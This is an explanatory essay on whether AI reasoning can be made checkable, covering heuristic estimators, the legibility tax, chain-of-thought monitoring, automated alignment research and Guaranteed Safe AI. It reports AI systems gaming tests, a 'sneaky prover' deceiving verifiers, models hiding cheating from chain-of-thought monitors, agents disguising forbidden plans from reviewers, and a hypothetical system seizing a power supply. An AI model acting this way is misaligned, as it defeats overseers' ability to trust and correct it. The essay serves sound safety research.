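A clause with three different variables fails for one of their eight possible settings, so a random setting makes it true with probability 7/8. If the clauses are independent, all 40 are true with probability (7/8)<sup>40</sup>, or about 0.48 per cent. This gives an estimate of about 5,022.5 solutions.

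Now someone points out that one clause contains "*a*" and another contains "not *a*". The first can fail only when *a* is false and the second only when *a* is true, so they never fail together. The probability that both are true is therefore 1 − 1/8 − 1/8 = 3/4. If the clauses were independent, it would be (7/8)<sup>2</sup> = 49/64, which is slightly higher. Replacing 49/64 with 3/4 lowers the estimate to about 4,920.

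A computer could count these solutions exactly in a moment. With 200 variables there would be about 10<sup>60</sup> settings to try, yet the estimate would take hardly any more work than before. Each step of the estimate is easy to check by rule, but unlike a proof, the estimate can be overturned by something nobody has noticed yet.

Christiano and colleagues describe a case where this happened. Fermat's last theorem states that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. If being a cube were independent of being a sum of two cubes, the equation for *n* = 3 would almost certainly have solutions, though very few. But mathematicians found that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one. Since there are no small solutions, there are none, and the estimated probability that a solution exists drops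 from nearly 1 to 0.

Such reversals seem uncommon. In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured that three fourth powers never add up to another fourth power. The presumption of independence predicts infinitely many but very rare exceptions, and a mathematician found one in 1988.

### What if the prover chooses the evidence?

Christiano and colleagues' counterpart to a proof checker is a program called a heuristic estimator. It takes a claim and a set of arguments, which may point out relationships, and returns its best estimate. They list six properties it should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and an irrelevant argument should not change the estimate. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) continued the search with a different approach, under the name deductive estimation.

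A prover could still mislead a good estimator by telling it only part of the truth. Suppose that in the formula above, ten pairs of clauses clash over a variable, as in the example, and the other 20 clauses form ten pairs that share one literal (a variable or its negation) and no other variable. Two clauses that share a literal are both true with probability 25/32, slightly more than 49/64. The estimate from all 20 pairs is about 5,002. A prover that mentioned only the clashing pairs would lower it to about 4,087, and one that mentioned only the sharing pairs would raise it to about 6,147.

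Christiano and colleagues accept that someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find some. An opponent could correct the estimate here by pointing out the missing pairs, but would first have to find them.

### ARC's results in 2025 and 2026

ARC wants to use such estimates to find out how often a network will do something disastrous. The usual method is to run the network on random inputs and count the failures. But 10,000 trials have only a 1 per cent chance of revealing a failure that happens once in a million uses. If people use the network ten million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

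*Low probability estimation*, a talk by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes methods that estimate the chance of rare outputs by analysing a network's internal workings, and that did better than simple sampling. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the group reorganised its research in 2025 around outperforming random sampling. Its guiding conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that whatever people can estimate by running a network on random inputs, they should be able to estimate at least as well by analysing its structure.

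The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a method that gave significantly better estimates than random sampling for wide networks, which have many neurons in each layer. The method starts with the probabilities of different inputs and works out approximately how each layer changes them, without running the network on any particular input. It refines an algorithm from the 2022 paper.

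These networks were untrained and had random weights. Random weights have little structure, so treating their effects as independent should work unusually well. Training creates relationships between weights, and people would need to find those relationships in a network that has learned more than they know. For example, a trained network might behave well except when its input contains a certain 20-digit number. An estimator that didn't account for this exception could treat the weights that cause it as noise and estimate that the network was safe.

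The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains how the organisation would use an estimator that could resist such tricks. Developers would estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and keep training it until the estimate was acceptably low. They could also use a second tool to test whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". In the diamond example, the camera normally shows the diamond because the diamond is there. If the predictor predicted the same picture for a different reason, the tool could raise an alarm, even if nobody understood the thief's plan.

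Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 to work on this programme, which he calls "an ambitious bet" in *returning to arc*. Besides the estimator, the plan needs a mathematical function that scores how good every output, or every resulting state of the world, is. The function may be far too slow to run, but someone has to write it down. A function for finding the largest of four numbers takes one line, but one for running a particle accelerator safely would have to cover every way the machine could hurt someone.

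## What does checkable reasoning cost in capability?

Even if people can't prove what a trained network will do, they can require an AI system to reason only in steps they can check. That system would have to compete with systems that can use any method that works. A pathologist would face a similar handicap if her hospital let her use only the signs of cancer she could describe in writing. Her diagnoses would be easy to check, but she would miss tumours her colleagues recognised at a glance.

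The EA Forum's *alignment tax* defines the term as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes performance, cost and date, because a safer system may work less well, cost more or arrive later. Checkable reasoning can be less competitive in all three ways, though the disadvantage is much larger in some fields than in others.

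### Expert systems

Many leading AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s were expert systems. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford, used several hundred written rules to recommend antibiotics. Under one rule for blood infections, if the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut, there was suggestive evidence (strength 0.7) that they were *Bacteroides*. A doctor who doubted a recommendation could ask for the rules behind it.

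MYCIN chose treatments well. In a test published in 1979, eight specialists graded treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had prescribed them. They found 65 per cent of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

Writing and maintaining the rules took a lot of work. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to work out which parts each customer's computer needed. XCON saved the company a lot of money, but it grew to thousands of rules, and a team had to keep rewriting them as the products changed. In other fields, experts couldn't supply the rules at all. For example, nobody managed to write down how to tell a cat from a dog in a photograph, even though anyone can do it.

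For years, Stockfish's developers wrote the chess program's method of scoring positions by hand, using ideas that chess players would recognise, such as the safety of the king. In 2020, when Stockfish was already one of the strongest programs, they added a small neural network that had learned to score positions from examples. Against the old version, the new one typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. The developers later removed the handwritten method.

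Christiano gave Filan, the host of AXRP, one reason for this kind of result. A network with a billion parameters can hold knowledge that doesn't fit into text. For example, it might simulate how atoms move, with its parameters describing where each atom goes next. A manual containing a billion numbers would be much harder for a training process to search for than the network. Someone with the manual could tell where the atoms were, but not where the people were.

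### Why even a moderate cost matters

A company that kept its expert system too long lost some business, but Christiano thinks developers of advanced AI would lose much more by choosing a slower method. He told 80,000 Hours that if property were completely secure, people could be careful, because they could stay on their own land and take their time. But most resources in the universe are unclaimed, he said, and those with the best technology will reach them first.

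He also doubted that the first developer would have much of a lead. Its rivals would have systems almost as good, so it couldn't be choosy about how it used its own. He guessed that if 10 per cent of powerful systems were aligned, people would get roughly 10 per cent of the value they would get if all were. By this estimate, a safe method would achieve little if few developers adopted it.

In 2021 Christiano told Filan that he guessed the cost of getting the same work from an AI system was halving about once a year. At that rate, a method that doubles the cost puts its users one year behind, and one that multiplies it by ten puts them 3.3 years behind. He also expected only one to five years to pass between AI systems doubling human productivity and making human labour obsolete, so a developer 3.3 years behind might miss most of that period.

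These are rough guesses. The expense also matters less if people need the safe system only once. Christiano described researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that is pessimistic about aligning today's kind of AI, as willing to go to huge expense for a single task, after which they would hope to find a way to make the world safe. A proof a thousand times as expensive as an unchecked answer might be acceptable for that purpose, but not for running a company every day.

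The EA Forum credits Christiano with two responses to an alignment tax, finding ways to bear it and reducing it. Governments could help with the first by requiring every developer to bear it. As a way to reduce it, Christiano suggested to Filan that people follow a system's deductions step by step only during training. Their assessments would be used as rewards to train a second system, which would then work at full speed. This moves most of the extra time and work into training, but nobody then checks the reasoning behind what the second system does.

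### The legibility tax

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to measure what people lose by asking for solutions they can follow. They used arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. In one, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The model has to write out a solution and give the father's age, 45.

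OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers first rewarded a large model only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose a lot, but its solutions became longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later they became largely unintelligible. The researchers then gave human contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. The contractors took longer and made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from less heavily trained models. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where a check would be most useful.

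To keep the solutions readable, the researchers trained the large model, the prover, together with a much smaller one, the verifier. Pretraining the prover had taken about a thousand times as much computation as pretraining the verifier. Each round of training had two stages.

1. The verifier sees correct and incorrect solutions and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover receives one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

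The verifier then trained on the sneaky solutions in the next round, so the same trick was less likely to work twice. In an early round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. Later, it wrote that Shawna was 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would have accepted the solution, but Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, not five times.

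After several rounds, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the original model's. The helpful prover was also more accurate than the original model, but it gained only half as much accuracy as a model rewarded for correct answers alone. If that model had improved from 40 to 80 per cent, for example, the helpful prover would have reached 60 per cent. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax.

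The method worked only when the verifier was smaller than the prover, but not too much smaller. With a verifier 10,000 times smaller, training became unstable. When the two were the same size, the prover was accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. Within the useful range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack the verifiers in three ways, and after the first round none of them beat a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size.

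People became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The training therefore made explanations clearer but probably also made deception more effective. The sneaky prover is useful for training and testing verifiers, but a developer would have to make sure nobody used it for anything else.

Losing half of the improvement is a lot for such easy problems, but the experiment may overstate the loss. The same text had to serve as both the prover's thinking and its explanation. The helpful and sneaky provers were also one model with different instructions, which may have lowered the helpful prover's accuracy. On the other hand, the researchers knew every correct answer, which they wouldn't for a superhuman system's hardest problems. The verifier was also a neural network that had learned to tell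 good solutions from bad ones, so it had blind spots of its own and didn't check solutions by rule.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported a much smaller loss of performance in 2025. It had trained R1-Zero mainly by rewarding correct answers, and the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For a later model, R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. However, keeping to one language is a much weaker requirement than letting someone find every mistake in 45 seconds.

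### Thinking freely and proving afterwards

A system could avoid part of the tax by thinking however it likes and then writing an argument for other people to check. Suppose it claims that 21 is the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462. It can support this with two facts:

- 1,071 = 51 × 21 and 462 = 22 × 21
- 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21

The first line shows that 21 divides both numbers. Any other number that divides both must also divide the left side of the second line, so it divides 21 and can't be larger. A person can check this with a pocket calculator. The proof is equally good whether the system found the answer by a standard method, by guessing or by recognising a pattern. In 2024, Noga Amit and colleagues trained a language model to supply proofs of this kind with its answers.

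Kirchner and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for longer solutions. One model would reason in whatever way made it most accurate, and a second would turn that reasoning into a justification that people could follow. They think this might greatly reduce or even remove the legibility tax. But if the first model relies on knowledge learned from millions of examples, there may be no short argument for the second model to write.

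This arrangement leaves the system's real reasoning unseen. For the number 21, that doesn't matter, because the two facts settle the question. But suppose 1,000 accelerator designs meet the engineers' specification, and the system chooses one that also gives it control of the site's power supply. It could prove that this design meets the specification, but only its reasoning would reveal why it preferred that design to the other 999.

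### How much work is a formal proof?

Mathematicians have long thought freely and written the proof afterwards, but a machine-checkable proof takes much more writing. Freek Wiedijk, a computer scientist who studied proof assistants, estimated in the 2000s that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a week. An author must fill in skipped steps and often has to formalise earlier results first.

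Verifying software can take even more work. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a formal proof that seL4, the small core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The program had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof about 200,000. Designing and writing the program took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took around 20, including work on tools that later projects could reuse. The finished program ran about as fast as comparable unverified ones, so the drawback of verifying it was almost entirely the extra labour.

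AI systems have greatly reduced this labour. In January 2024, the mathematicians Terence Tao and Alex Kontorovich set out to formalise in Lean a strong version of the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are. Eighteen months later, they and their collaborators had made only partial progress. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. announced that its AI system Gauss had finished the formalisation in three weeks. Human experts had written outlines for Gauss in ordinary language and guided it along the way, so the three weeks don't include all the work.

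Many results in OpenAI's October 2026 release have no Lean proofs, which shows that formalising still takes effort. As AI systems take over writing proofs, the human work of checking the formal statements will make up a larger share of that effort.

### When checks make a system more capable

So far, checking has looked like a burden. But a developer who can check answers cheaply can also use the checks for training. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five helpful properties:

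- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Someone can check a solution within seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check closely matches the solution's real quality.
- The check can rank solutions, and not merely accept or reject them.

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed arrangement works and measure the outer hexagon. Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that proposes solutions and improves on the best ones, has worked on problems like this. Wei predicts that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem with all five properties.

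DeepSeek's R1-Zero is strong evidence for the general idea. DeepSeek trained the model on mathematical and programming problems, using a program to check its answers and without giving it any worked solutions. During this training, the share of problems it got right on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students.

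It is less clear that such training teaches models anything new. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts, the original models solved at least as many problems, and often more. The training seems to have made models better at finding solutions they could already find occasionally. This is still very useful, because people rarely want to sort through hundreds of answers.

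Wei's argument is about checkable answers, and an answer can be checkable even if the reasoning behind it isn't. Kirchner and colleagues' first model also learned from checkable answers, and its solutions became unintelligible. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't train a model to explain its reasoning clearly.

Formal proof is an exception, because the proof is both the answer and the argument to be checked. Google DeepMind trained its system AlphaProof by having it attempt proofs and checking them with Lean. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry scored at silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them.

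A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Harmonic's Aristotle also solved five and wrote its proofs in Lean. Although the companies didn't test their systems under identical conditions, having to write a machine-checkable proof no longer reduced performance much in contest mathematics.

Few other fields have a check as good as Lean. Wei points out that checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. A model can get 86,400 results a day from a computer that tests one program a second, but only one result from a five-year diet trial.

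Christiano told Filan, for example, that it would be very hard to say which of two infrastructure funding bills was better. Searching through many possible bills is easy, because a developer can use more computation. Predicting what a bill would do is difficult, and a model can't improve at this by trial and error if nobody can grade its predictions.

Wei notes that people can make some tasks easier to check by preparing in advance, as when a teacher writes an answer key or a programmer writes tests. But trial and error will improve a model's performance on whatever the check measures, so the model can learn to pass the tests without doing the task. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found a model learning to do this while training on programming problems. It sometimes made a program stop early in a way that the tests counted as a success.

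### Can people trust a model's chain of thought?

Language models do much better on hard problems when they first write a chain of thought, usually in ordinary language. If the chain of thought recorded the reasoning that led to the answer, people could inspect it with little loss of capability.

But a model's description of its reasoning can be wrong. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the total, while another computed the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

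A chain of thought written before the answer can also leave out something important. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained models on tasks in which a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

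A model can use a hint without writing anything down, so these experiments may make chains of thought look less useful than they are. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested tasks too hard for a model to complete without written reasoning. Unless the researchers gave them a lot of help, the models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor, a second model that reads the first one's chain of thought. A plan to take over an accelerator's power supply would probably need many steps, so today's models might have to write much of it down, but a simple bias towards one design might not appear in the chain of thought at all.

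Baker and colleagues found that a monitor caught 95 per cent of the cheating in their programming tasks when it could read the model's chain of thought, and only 60 per cent when it could see just the model's actions. They then penalised the model for thoughts about cheating. When the penalty was too strong, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Developers who want to use the chain of thought as evidence therefore have a reason not to train it to look good. Kirchner and colleagues had earlier given the same concern as one reason to separate a model's thinking from its explanation.

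But a chain of thought that developers don't train directly may become harder to read. Training on correct answers rewards any text that helps the model reach them, even if people can't understand it. R1-Zero's mixture of languages was an early example. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published reasoning from OpenAI's model o3 in which words such as "disclaim" and "vantage" appeared where they made little sense to readers.

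Developers might also replace the words altogether. If a model chooses each word or part of a word from a list of 100,000, that choice can carry at most about 17 bits of information, while the model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues, working with Meta, built a model that could pass this state directly to its next step of reasoning instead of writing a word. It did worse than a model with a written chain of thought on grade-school mathematics, but better on logic puzzles that required planning. If such methods become better in general, developers who keep the reasoning in words will give up some capability, much as Stockfish's developers did until they replaced its hand-written evaluation with a neural network.

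For now, the loss in capability may be acceptable. In December 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, and that current amounts of reinforcement learning didn't seem to make monitoring much harder. They also found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match the ability of a larger one that reasoned briefly and be easier to monitor, but it used more computation for each answer.

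## Would checkable reasoning solve the alignment problem?

Christiano defines an AI system as aligned if it tries to do what people want. Checking a system's reasoning doesn't make it aligned in this sense, even if people accept the drawbacks of checking. Checking only lets people use work from a system whose aims they don't know. Some researchers hope this work could include alignment research that helps people build systems they can trust.

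### Building on checked advice

The argument for this plan has three premises:

1. People can use an AI system's advice without trusting the system, as long as the advice passes a sound check.
2. Advice that passes such a check can help people build safer AI systems.
3. Each generation of safer systems can help people check more than they could before, including work on the next generation.

Formal proof supports the premise about untrusted advice. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems* that no AI system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and that people can check an AI's proofs with little effort, whatever its aims are.

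In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a plan that they doubt would work. An AI, Agent 0, helps people gather evidence about whether its successor, Agent 1, is safe, then Agent 1 helps them with Agent 2, and so on. If each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, the research needed for the next step may remain feasible. Their plan requires people to trust Agent 0, but they wouldn't need to if they had a sound way to check its arguments. Mistakes could still accumulate from one generation to the next, as they do in a long argument.

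In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a related hope that developers might limit early systems, for example by training them only to write the code a particular person would write, and still get a lot of alignment research out of them. He warns that the same systems could speed up work on more powerful AI, so the plan depends on developers putting safety research first.

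The argument depends most on the premise that checked advice can help build safer systems. Proof assistants already let people use proofs from untrusted sources, and if one generation of AI systems could produce alignment research that people can check, a better generation could probably produce more. But nobody has shown that the research needed to align a superhuman system comes in a form that people can check.

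### Is alignment research easier to check than to do?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks people won't be able to check the work that matters. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he argues that a plan powerful enough to keep the world safe from dangerous AI would work because the system knew things that people didn't, so people couldn't use their own knowledge to foresee all its effects. If they could, he says, the system would be weaker than they are in that field.

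Yudkowsky also thinks people will get only one attempt at alignment that matters. He imagines a textbook from the future that contains all the simple solutions that really work. Without it, he expects people to make that attempt with the equivalent of sigmoids. For decades, most neural networks used sigmoid functions to transform the numbers passing through them, until researchers found that a simpler function, the ReLU, worked better.

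Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly take control from people. But he thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong, and clearly overconfident, about checking. In his experience, checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. When a reader asked for examples, he mentioned theoretical computer science, where a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea that he could never have had himself. It is also far easier to find out whether a computer chip works than to build one.

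The history of the ReLU gives some support to both of them. Once someone had proposed it, other researchers could confirm that it worked much more easily than they could have invented it. But they did this by training networks and looking at the results, and a failed experiment did very little harm. Running such an experiment with a superhuman system might itself cause a disaster.

Later in 2022, in a discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, Christiano argued that researchers could run many of the experiments on weaker systems. He thought they could almost certainly study reward hacking this way before it became dangerous. Alfour doubted that the solutions would still work outside the lab. For example, a system that can keep notes on the internet may store some of its knowledge there, where tools for reading its weights won't find it.

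John Wentworth, who criticised Barstad's argument networks, thinks his disagreement with Christiano is mostly about whether checking is generally easy. If it were, he writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, people could safely delegate almost anything. But he expects that if he picked a random object in his house, such as a keyboard or a chair, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a defect that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix defects that buyers don't notice. Wentworth had already argued that people who outsource alignment research to AI would be like a client who doesn't understand the work he is paying for.

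Wentworth accepts that some work is easy to evaluate, but he thinks this is mainly true where people have a solid mathematical description of what they care about, as in much of physics. He thinks alignment doesn't have one yet. Christiano's examples mostly come from fields with such a description or with cheap experiments, and the people who did that work usually weren't trying to fool anyone.

Alignment researchers don't have to check every possible proposal, though. They could reject any they can't check. No method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop, but someone who wants a program that stops can ask for one with a proof and reject any that comes without one. This approach would help only if some checkable proposal were also good enough, which Yudkowsky denies.

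Barstad proposes asking a possibly deceptive system for small programs instead of solutions. Someone who wants good chess moves, for instance, could request a program that finds them, test it in many games and have other systems inspect its code. The system could hide something in the program, but Barstad thinks hidden exceptions tend to make code less general. A calculator with special circuitry for 237 + 418 would look suspicious. People could also get several systems to write the program independently and compare the results. He leaves open how far this would work outside games and software. Nobody can test an alignment method as easily as a chess program, although researchers have recently come close for some kinds of bad behaviour.

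### What automated researchers achieved in 2026

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's false beliefs and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would read about earlier attempts, propose a training method and describe it in a short paper. After another model approved the code, the agent used the method to train a small language model for about half an hour. A separate program then measured the trained model's behaviour on three to five benchmarks.

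For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53 per cent. The program also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

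The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know that the researchers had held back one more benchmark for each problem. The top-scoring method improved the result on this hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The methods the researchers selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the researchers then tested. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that people had worked on, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat it. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best method was also selected from roughly 150 scored methods, so its score probably included some luck.

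In another experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the agent had raised the early version's score to 65 per cent on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. This resembles one step of the plan in which each generation helps align the next, but the experiment covered only the ten problems the agent was trying to fix.

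People could measure whether the agents' methods worked, so they didn't have to judge how convincing the agents' papers were. The experiment therefore supports Christiano for failures with good benchmarks. It also shows why the measurements need protection, because a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance. Others imitated the benchmarks in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model reviewing it. Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid being caught.

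### Ten good studies and one bad assumption

Benchmarks help much less with the question that matters most to Bowkis and colleagues, which is whether a new system is scheming, or covertly pursuing an aim of its own. Researchers can't safely find out by giving a superhuman system the chance to seize power and watching what it does, so they have to test something else and judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement is unreliable on such questions and that AI systems trained on it will inherit its errors.

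They also expect these errors to be harder to spot than those in human research. Training on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

Sound studies can together support the wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies each test whether a system is scheming. An honest system always passes, and a scheming one passes each test half the time. If researchers start with a 50 per cent probability that the system is scheming, and it passes all ten tests, that probability falls to about 0.1 per cent, provided the tests are independent.

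But suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that all ten studies rely on the same mistaken assumption, in which case a scheming system would pass every test. The probability that the system is scheming is now about 17 per cent. A reviewer could check every study, find each one correctly carried out, and still be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, one of the inventors of debate, think existing debate methods don't deal with this satisfactorily. Repeating the studies wouldn't help unless someone questioned the shared assumption.

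### Guaranteed Safe AI

A more ambitious programme would replace many of these judgements with mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. It may require a complete proof or a proven limit on the probability of failure.

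Tegmark and Omohundro, who also worked on the 2024 paper, give a machine that makes DNA to order as one of their examples. They imagine terrorists using AI to design a virus and paying a laboratory to make it. They propose synthesisers that will not run without a proof of safety.

A simple version could use a list of dangerous sequences. The specification would be that the machine never makes DNA containing a run of, say, 50 letters from any sequence on the list. The world model would need hardly any biology. Its main assumption would be that the machine makes the sequence in its memory and nothing else. Engineers could then prove that the screening program meets the specification for every possible order, and the machine could check this proof before running the program.

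This would guarantee that nobody could get a listed sequence past the program, but some dangerous sequences wouldn't be on the list. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that existing screening software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned versions that seemed most likely to work.

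A better specification would be about harm instead of letters, and might require that an order have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing something that causes disease. The world model would then have to describe how molecules affect the human body. An AI system would use that model to write a proof for each order, and the synthesiser would make only the orders whose proofs passed. Nobody at the laboratory would have to understand the proofs, but the synthesiser would reject a harmless order if the AI system couldn't prove it was harmless.

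### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics doubted that proofs could make AI safe long before this programme had a name. Roman Yampolskiy's survey *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who pointed out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. A more immediate problem is that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to identify toxic molecules, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, because toxicity also depends on what human cells contain. In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson argued that nobody is close to having the biological models or measurements that such proofs would need.

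Even simple machines can differ from their models. In some memory chips, repeatedly reading one row of cells can change the data in a neighbouring row. An attacker's program can use this to alter memory that it was correctly proved unable to change, because the proof assumed that memory keeps its contents. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the proofs down to the hardware, with chips and sensors that detect tampering, but those proofs would still rest on assumptions about physics.

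Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong about each order, a guarantee for the next 100,000 orders has at least about a 90 per cent chance of holding. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least lets other people see and challenge them. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't establish whether one in a million is the right figure.

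They also argue that an AI system can't carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably unless it can predict the world well, so if such systems are possible, accurate world models are too. But people may not be able to inspect a model that exists only in a network's weights. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it may be impossible for a model of human behaviour to be both accurate and understandable. They propose allowing for many possible behaviours and requiring the proof to cover all of them. In the synthesiser example, the model could assume that a customer might do anything with the product. That would be safe, but it would rule out many useful orders.

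### Can anyone define harm?

Writing the specification is just as difficult. A laboratory may need part of a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine, so a rule against all such fragments would block useful research. A looser rule might permit fragments that someone could misuse. The specification might also rely on something easier to measure than harm, such as similarity to known toxins. An AI system that searches hard for permitted designs may then find harmful ones that don't resemble known toxins.

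Dalrymple and colleagues, who don't claim to have a general definition of harm, suggest starting with narrow specifications, like the list of sequences, and erring on the side of caution. AI systems could help people write better specifications by finding cases where two proposed ones give different results. Sometimes a whole machine is easier to specify than its parts. For a car, it is easier to define a collision than to define what it means for the software to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

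Since 2024, AI systems have improved faster at writing proofs than people have at writing the models and specifications those proofs need. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro cited a Meta system that proved 82.6 per cent of the theorems in a collection called Metamath. By 2026, AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs of new mathematical results. That year, Avni and colleagues' proof-carrying outputs put part of the programme into practice, but only for rules that a computer can evaluate directly, such as tax calculations. The 2025 improvement in DNA screening came from testing software on redesigned toxins, not from a proof of harmlessness. The programme's proponents always expected narrow applications to come first, and so far only those look achievable.

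### True statements that mislead

An adviser can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose an AI system runs 20 safety tests on its successor, which passes 15 and fails five. If the system reports only the 15 passes, people could confirm every statement in its report and still think the successor is much safer than it is.

A proof that the successor passed all 20 tests couldn't mislead them in this way. Adding premises to a deductively valid argument never stops its conclusion from following, so no omitted fact could undermine the proof. Most arguments about the safety of a new system only make their conclusions probable, so omitted facts can undermine them.

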